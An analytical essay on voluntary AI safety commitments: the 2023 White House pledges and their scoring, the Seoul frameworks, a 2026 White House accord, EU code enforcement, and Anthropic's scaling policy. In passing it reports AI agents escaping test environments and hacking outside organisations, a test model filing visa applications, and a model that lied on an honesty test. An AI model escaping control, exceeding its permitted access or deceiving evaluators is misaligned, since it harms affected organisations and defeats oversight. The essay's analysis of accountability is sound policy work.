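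The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the commitments outlasted it. The White House never set up a way to monitor the companies' actions or report on them to the public, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw.

### A deadline in Seoul

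The sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 included several companies from outside the United States, among them Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out when a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would keep its models below that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model below the threshold.

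The Seoul pledge went further than the 2023 commitments because keeping it could mean giving up a product. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

The deadline seems to have had an effect. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain those. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached, although xAI's framework was only a draft. They were responding to a fixed date and a promise that anyone could check by looking for a document. The commitments set no penalty for the eight companies that had not published a framework.

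Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder, because that depends on tests and decisions that outsiders rarely see.

### Scoring sixteen companies

The 2023 commitments had no such document to look for, so Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then looked for evidence, published by each company before the end of 2024, that it had done what each indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

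The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four indicators, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the 17% in its abstract fits the individual scores. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The average for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero, which is surprising because a company that offers rewards normally wants people to know about them.

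Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%. But only eight of the sixteen companies made models that produce audio or images. The other eight received full marks, largely because they had nothing to label. The four labelling indicators are worth 13 percentage points of a company's total score.

The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Inflection's score supports that explanation. The company signed in the first round but scored 36.7%, below the second group's average, after most of its staff had left for Microsoft in early 2024.

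The other six first signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that develop the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the ten companies outside the forum. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help members meet their voluntary commitments, and this may have raised their scores. But its members are also the companies most likely to have safety teams and detailed model reports anyway. As with Responsible Care in the chemical industry, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from membership and how much from the kind of company that joins.

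### What published evidence leaves out

A low score may mean only that a company did not publish what it had done. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well but not describe its defences, since doing so could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so others could probably disclose more.

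A high score does not prove good conduct either. Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so companies largely controlled their own scores. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

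The total also depends on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting has seven and model weights three, so a company could ignore the security of its model weights and still score 90%. Someone mainly worried about theft of a dangerous model would give that commitment a much larger share of the score.

The biggest gap is that Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so the scores have no comparison. King and Lenox had data on non-members for chemical companies. Without similar data here, OpenAI's score of 83.3% does not show how much of its testing and reporting came from its promise. For instance, every company met the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues note the market clearly rewards.

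They recommend that signatories of future commitments publish a report after about six months, explaining what they did to meet each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken without it. They also want commitments to be more precise and tailored to each type of company, since a pledge to secure model weights means little for a company that mostly uses other developers' models.

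### Whether scorecards changed anything

Scorecards might work by embarrassing companies into doing better. The best example in AI is still the 2018 audit of face-analysis software, after which IBM and Microsoft sharply reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women. The audit measured a specific fault, and its researchers could repeat the test a year later. Most safety pledges contain nothing so easy to measure.

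The evidence on safety and transparency is mixed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shares an author with the White House study, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. Its average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit reports and many disclosed information for the first time. In 2025 it fell to about 40, although the researchers had also revised the indicators. Being scored can evidently lead a company to disclose more, at least for a while, though disclosing a practice is easier than changing it.

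Other scorecards judge companies by their creators' view of good practice, whether or not the companies promised to follow it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade the leading developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Alibaba the lowest, a D−. Unlike a study of whether companies kept their promises, this kind of scorecard can also put pressure on companies that made none. But a company can more easily dismiss a bad grade by saying it never accepted the standard.

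Scores may also work indirectly by giving campaigners information they can use. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of an older index that rates technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. This would help solve the information problem customers face, but somebody still has to act on the information.

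### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026, an AI system from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several developers were calling for a slower pace of development. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed what the White House called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI.

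The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they worked, and set up a board committee to review the findings. According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), the controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and the staff responsible should have enough authority to stop it from hacking other systems.

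Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". The White House announced no way to enforce it.

Zuckerberg, who runs one of the companies that the accord was supposed to restrain, reportedly drafted it, according to reports cited in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before, a source told Semafor for Gold (2026), *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. A company drafting its own obligations is unlikely to choose any that it would struggle to meet. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had already promised to. That does not make the steps worthless, and Zuckerberg described them as a start.

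Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments. Staying out did them no obvious harm. On the day of the signing, Trump promised the whole industry that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for restrictions, so the two companies could expect the same light treatment as the six signatories. Regulatory favour can draw companies into a commitment only if the government withholds some of it from those that refuse.

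Experts disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord noted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

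### Auditors, board committees and a federal task force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the group. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also run a working group on the accord, so they are the closest thing the accord has to overseers.

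The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned AI companies that slow incident reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and hacks early. However, the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so the warning carried no clear penalty.

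The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published a set of dates that the six companies had agreed with the task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Step for each company | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
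| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Have independent board members meet to check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

More than two months after signing, the companies had agreed when to hire auditors and convene their board committees. If the Seoul pledges are a guide, the dates will help with steps that outsiders can easily confirm, such as naming an auditor. All the commitments remain voluntary, the board meeting is only an aim, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

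These audits could reveal more than Responsible Care's certification did, because the auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work. How much the audits reveal will depend largely on whether auditors test if a model can escape its controls or merely confirm that the company has written controls down.

The auditors will also depend for business on the companies they audit. A company can pick a lenient auditor or replace a strict one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The accord includes nothing like the "vigilant incentives" that Bova and colleagues proposed for private regulators. The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, whereas INPO's grades went to rival chief executives.

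### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive statement

Even a promise with no legal penalty attached can create legal risk, because American law forbids businesses to deceive the public. The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. A company's claims about its safety practices therefore have to be true, even if it was free to say nothing.

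Online privacy followed this path. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises it had made to users, and Facebook settled by accepting a legally binding order. Facebook later agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order, but not until 2019, eight years after the original charges.

Some safety promises are much easier than others to enforce under deception law. A company that falsely says it tests every model before release has misstated a fact, but one that sincerely promised to test its models and later changed its mind is harder to pursue. This is especially true if it announces the change, as Google did when it dropped its weapons promise. A phrase like "robust internal controls" may also be too vague for anyone to prove false. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid the precise commitments that Wang and colleagues recommend.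 It also gives them a reason not to sign at all, since a company that doesn't sign has made no claim that could turn out to be untrue.

California has partly closed this gap for the largest developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish and follow a safety framework much like the one promised in Seoul. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. These developers must now meet a central part of the Seoul commitments whether or not they signed them.

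On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the state's Superior Court in San Francisco, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and of being a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

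These two accusations have very different implications for voluntary commitments. To show deception, California has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, and a company can create one without having promised anything. If California won on nuisance alone, the case would make unsafe testing more expensive but would do little to settle whether companies are liable for broken promises. The court has not yet ruled on either accusation.

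A state investigation can also uncover evidence that a scorecard cannot. Bonta had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and served a subpoena on OpenAI within about a day of the White House signing, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The study of the 2023 commitments, which ranked OpenAI first, relied on what companies chose to publish. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported on internal emails indicating that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack, as Duball recounts. The study and the emails cover different periods, so one does not disprove the other. But a deception case needs emails of that kind, and a company would be unlikely to publish them.

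Federal action of this kind looks less likely. The FTC is the main federal agency that polices deceptive statements, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that works with the companies on the accord. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

Private lawsuits add to the risk. OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, brought under a California law against unauthorised computer access, so the case does not depend on what the company promised. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report cited by Duball. If California wins its deception claim, the six signatories will have reason to check that their auditors' findings match what they tell the public,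 while Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, will have one fewer promise to defend.

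## The European code of practice and the companies that did not sign

The European Commission, the EU's executive, offers simpler supervision to companies that sign its July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and warns other companies to expect more questions. The White House, by contrast, promised light treatment to the whole AI industry, including companies that refused to sign its 2026 accord.

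This is regulatory favour, in which a government treats companies better because they joined a commitment. Testing for it requires comparing a signatory with a company that did not sign but behaves equally well. If officials ask a signatory fewer questions only because it has a better safety record, signing did not cause the better treatment.

### A voluntary way to meet a legal duty

The EU's AI Act is legally binding on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

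Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The code adds no legal duties. It describes one way to fulfil the existing ones, in three chapters:

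- The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model.
- The copyright chapter explains how to set up a policy that complies with EU copyright law.
- The safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, so it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

The third chapter is the most demanding. One of its commitments requires a company to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The company must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret this commitment, so a company that signs the code can evidently still be unsure what it has to do.

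### What signatories gain

Signatories that follow the code have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the difference in more detail, and the table combines its answers with the Act's rule on fines.

| | Signatory | Abstainer |
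|---|---|---|
| **Legal duties** | The AI Act | The same |
| **Proof of compliance** | Following the code | Other adequate means, such as a "gap analysis" comparing its measures with the code's |
| **Supervision** | Focuses on whether the company follows the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to models |
| **Delays in adopting the code's measures** | The AI Office presumes good faith at first and offers to help | No equivalent assurance |
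| **Fines** | The Commission takes commitments under the code into account | No such commitments to consider |
| **Changing its mind** | May withdraw at any time | May sign at any time |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects to ask more questions of companies that did not sign because it will know less about how they comply. On that reasoning, the extra questions are meant to get information that a signature would have provided, not to punish the companies.

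Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, so even a small discount for signing the code could be worth more than the paperwork that signing saves. But the Act only requires the Commission to take a company's commitments into account and does not set a discount.

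In the earlier example of ten firms and a purely voluntary pledge, a firm that abstained lost 0.5 units for each rival that had joined, so nobody wanted to go first. Under the code, a firm that doesn't sign would face the Commission's extra questions even if no rival had signed. It also can't win much business by avoiding the code's burden, because the AI Act binds it too.

Suppose meeting the legal duties costs a company 10 units whether or not it signs the code. Signing adds 1 unit for the code's specific measures, while not signing adds 2 for extra paperwork and questions, so the company signs because its total is 11 rather than 12. If it expects the code's measures to cost 3 units more than the law requires, signing would bring the total to 13, so it doesn't sign. Meta's stated reasons for refusing resemble this second case.

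### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full code. The list still included all five of those companies, along with Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and several smaller European firms. The Commission did not explain why the list had shrunk.

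Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta still had not signed when enforcement began. Meta was not on the September list.

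The Commission says the code helps companies meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones", as quoted in a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. But Kaplan had a point, because the Act tells developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks without specifying the four kinds of responsibility that the code's safety chapter requires them to assign. Companies that sign the code agree to be supervised against that more detailed text. Meta can comply in another way, but the Commission will expect it to explain how its measures compare with the code's.

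Meta signed the White House accord, which no regulator enforces, so it does not object to every shared commitment. Nvidia also signed that accord but is not on the EU's list of signatories to the code.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the simpler proof of compliance for that chapter, so xAI must demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

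No Chinese developer was on the September list. Chinese developers have not refused all international commitments, since Zhipu AI signed the Seoul pledge in 2024. They may have less to gain from the Commission's favour because several publish their model weights. Anyone in Europe can run those models on their own computers, and restricting the developer's access to the EU market would not remove the copies. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) makes a similar point about open weights after describing Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The AI Act still applies to these developers if they offer their models in the EU.

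### Whether abstainers have faced more scrutiny

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right, companies gain less by refusing to sign, because they cannot avoid the code's standards that way.

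A formal request has legal force. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company. The Commission can also evaluate the company's models, tell the company to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine it for breaking the Act.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* how the Commission chose which companies to question. It sent questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to others, because it had already been in close dialogue with them. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions.

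Neither criterion depends directly on whether a company had signed the code. Signing may still help a company avoid a formal request, because signatories meet in a task force that the AI Office chairs, which makes close dialogue easier. A company that has not signed could also avoid a formal request by answering informal questions promptly.

Only 21 companies are publicly listed as signatories of the copyright chapter, so at least ten of the companies that received copyright questions had probably not signed it, though a few may have signed without agreeing to be listed. This doesn't show that companies that had not signed were more likely to receive a request, because that also depends on how many non-signatories offer general-purpose models.

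Virkkunen did not say which companies had received requests. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta has had to answer more questions than Google, which signed the full code. The Commission could settle this by publishing how many requests it sends to companies that signed and to companies that did not, with separate counts for the most advanced developers and for everyone else.

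### Possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the likely targets of formal investigations according to press reports, both signed the full code. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

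OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

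These cases show that a signature doesn't protect a company from scrutiny after a serious failure. They don't prove that signing is worthless, because the hacks brought the two companies to the Commission's attention, and no company that declined to sign is known to have had a comparable incident under the new powers. The Commission might have sent such a company a formal request soon after the powers began in August, instead of waiting until October.

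The Commission paid attention to the hacks even though both developers had signed the code, which is a strength of the European approach. Responsible Care lacked this strength, because US chemical companies that joined it had fewer planned government inspections regardless of how well they performed.

However, the Commission may not be able to penalise either company, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. If it doesn't, the main risk to a company that breaks a promise about internal testing would again be damage to its reputation.

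The record also gives some reason to doubt that signatories are more open. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. After OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." If officials still lack information about signatories, they have less reason to trust those companies more than the ones that did not sign.

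### How credible the extra scrutiny is

Signatories benefit only if the Commission supervises companies that didn't sign more closely, and it may lack the staff to do so. A Commission official told Soares that 38 people worked on the AI Office's safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed another 38 employees, but the EU has to approve them in its 2027 budget. If the office can barely keep up with its most urgent cases, it cannot send many extra questions to companies just because they didn't sign.

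Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This would be a sensible use of its staff, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be among the first companies it scrutinised, even though they signed the code. Smaller companies that did not sign might hardly be affected.

Politics could also protect American companies that did not sign, such as Meta. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to tighten AI regulation, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute,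 which favours stronger enforcement.

So far, the clearest disadvantage of not signing is having to prove compliance another way. There is no public evidence that the Commission has investigated or fined a company more readily because it did not sign. However, the enforcement powers were only four months old in early December 2026, and a large fine that openly took the code into account could quickly change how companies weigh signing.

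### What a code backed by law can say about voluntary promises

The code is arguably a poor guide to voluntary commitments. A signatory that reduces systemic risks may be doing so because the AI Act requires it, and the Act would still apply if the company withdrew from the code or the code did not exist. By contrast, when Google dropped its promise on weapons, no law required it to stay out of weapons work.

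This objection is persuasive about why companies comply, but less persuasive about why they sign. Signing was optional, and companies with the same legal duties made different choices. OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta did not sign. These choices are therefore some evidence of how companies respond when a government makes joining slightly easier than staying out.

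That evidence is also limited, because companies may have signed to look responsible or because their rivals had signed, rather than to get lighter supervision. Many had also promised a safety framework in Seoul, so the safety chapter may have required little extra work. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, as enforcement approached, OpenAI published an explanation of how its practices matched the code. The timing suggests that the approaching legal powers mattered as well as the signature.

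Regulatory favour strengthens a safety promise only while the government wants the company to keep it. A government can also press a company to weaken its commitments, as the Pentagon did when it penalised Anthropic for its limits on military use.

### Whether large companies shaped the rules

Another worry is that large developers could shape a code to suit themselves and burden smaller competitors. Large developers can afford to send experts to every consultation, and complying with a code that describes what they already do costs them little. Smaller companies might then have to copy those procedures or pay lawyers to explain why their own are just as good.

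Fines make it harder for a small company to refuse to sign. The fixed maximum of €15 million exceeds 3% of annual turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, and equals 30% for a company with turnover of €50 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but a small company may still sign a code it dislikes rather than test how lenient the Commission would be.

In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of "heavily" influencing the drafting to weaken the code, according to Space Daily. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the code. The campaigners' complaint differs somewhat from the worry about small companies, because a weaker code would be easier for every company to follow. The harm would fall mostly on the public, who would be less protected.

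Other large companies were among the loudest opponents. Shortly before the Commission published the code, the heads of nearly 50 of Europe's biggest companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause, saying the EU's complex rules threatened the bloc's ambitions in AI. Large companies disagreed about the code, so they were not a single lobby trying to impose it on smaller rivals.

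The drafting process also gave others a chance to influence the text. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the process and drew on more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. An open consultation does not show whose comments changed the text, but researchers could learn more by comparing successive drafts with the submissions from large developers, small companies and campaigners.

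The code's structure offers small companies some protection. Its most demanding chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which few small companies can afford to train. For the other two chapters, a ready-made documentation form and copyright policy may help a small company more than a large one with its own legal department. Some small European developers, such as Pleias, have signed the code.

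Large developers may have more influence than small ones over how the Commission applies and revises the code. The signatories' task force discusses how to apply the code consistently, and the AI Office must review it at least every two years. Companies that did not sign are not on the task force, but the Commission may still expect them to compare their practices with the revised code. Inviting small companies to the task force's discussions before they sign would give them some influence over the standard, and signing would still bring its other benefits.

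## Anthropic's attempt to raise rivals' standards through example and hiring

Anthropic has tried to pressure its rivals without a regulator's help, by adopting safety practices early and using its reputation to win staff and customers from companies without those practices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". The EU's code, by contrast, relies on a regulator to make staying outside it more burdensome.

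Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that Anthropic's aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and then use "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, good practices attract talented people, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

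Anthropic's strategy succeeds when a rival adopts a practice it would otherwise have skipped, even if the rival never signs anything. Such influence is hard to prove, because rivals rarely explain where their ideas came from and may have had other reasons to act.

### What rivals copied from the 2023 policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, or pause. The company described the safeguards for its next few models in detail and left those for much more capable models largely undefined.

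Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, about eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) says both companies followed "within a few months" and counts this as a success for the race to the top.

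The rivals mainly copied the structure of Anthropic's framework. Each company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic says some companies have also built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and models' answers, to block help with biological weapons. If Anthropic's example led to those classifiers, they are a more impressive result than the frameworks, which require little of a company until a model reaches a threshold. Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes turn away legitimate customers.

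The similarity could also have a common source. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with the evaluation group METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the basic idea. If several developers heard the same pitch, Anthropic may have been the first to act on it. Much of what came later was due to governments, since most of the other nine companies published their frameworks only after promising to do so in Seoul.

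Anthropic's influence is most plausible for OpenAI and Google, which published their safety frameworks before the Seoul deadline existed. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has "probably" improved some competitors' safety practices. Internal drafts from OpenAI and Google would show whether they had begun work before September 2023.

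Copying a policy is also easier than following it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several apparent lapses that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has recorded:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Critics said its framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its users' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
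- In the same month Google updated a version of Gemini 3 that then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. It first said that its evaluations of the earlier model applied, and later that it had done additional ones.
- xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

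The companies dispute some of these findings, and no one independent is responsible for settling such disputes before a release. Still, the cases suggest that Anthropic's example spread a type of document more reliably than the behaviour described in it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

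Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials did not prove the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

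Competition mattered too. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky wrote that the old policy put enormous pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a very damaging slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a company that both sets a threshold and decides whether it has crossed it will always be tempted to decide that it has not.

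GovAI concluded that honesty about these constraints was better, on balance, than keeping promises the company would not follow in practice. Anthropic also took on new duties to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to grade itself against public goals that it sets. Outsiders learn more from those reports than from the old policy, but the reports do not oblige Anthropic to stop.

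The revision could undermine the race to the top, because any rivals that follow Anthropic in tightening their rules may also follow it in loosening them. GovAI worried that some would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made part of their restraint conditional on their competitors. They approach the condition from opposite directions.

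| | OpenAI, from April 2025 | Anthropic, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | The safeguards in its own framework | The safeguards it expects to manage alone |
| **Condition** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations |
| **Effect** | OpenAI may loosen its requirements | Anthropic commits to staying in line with the recommendations |
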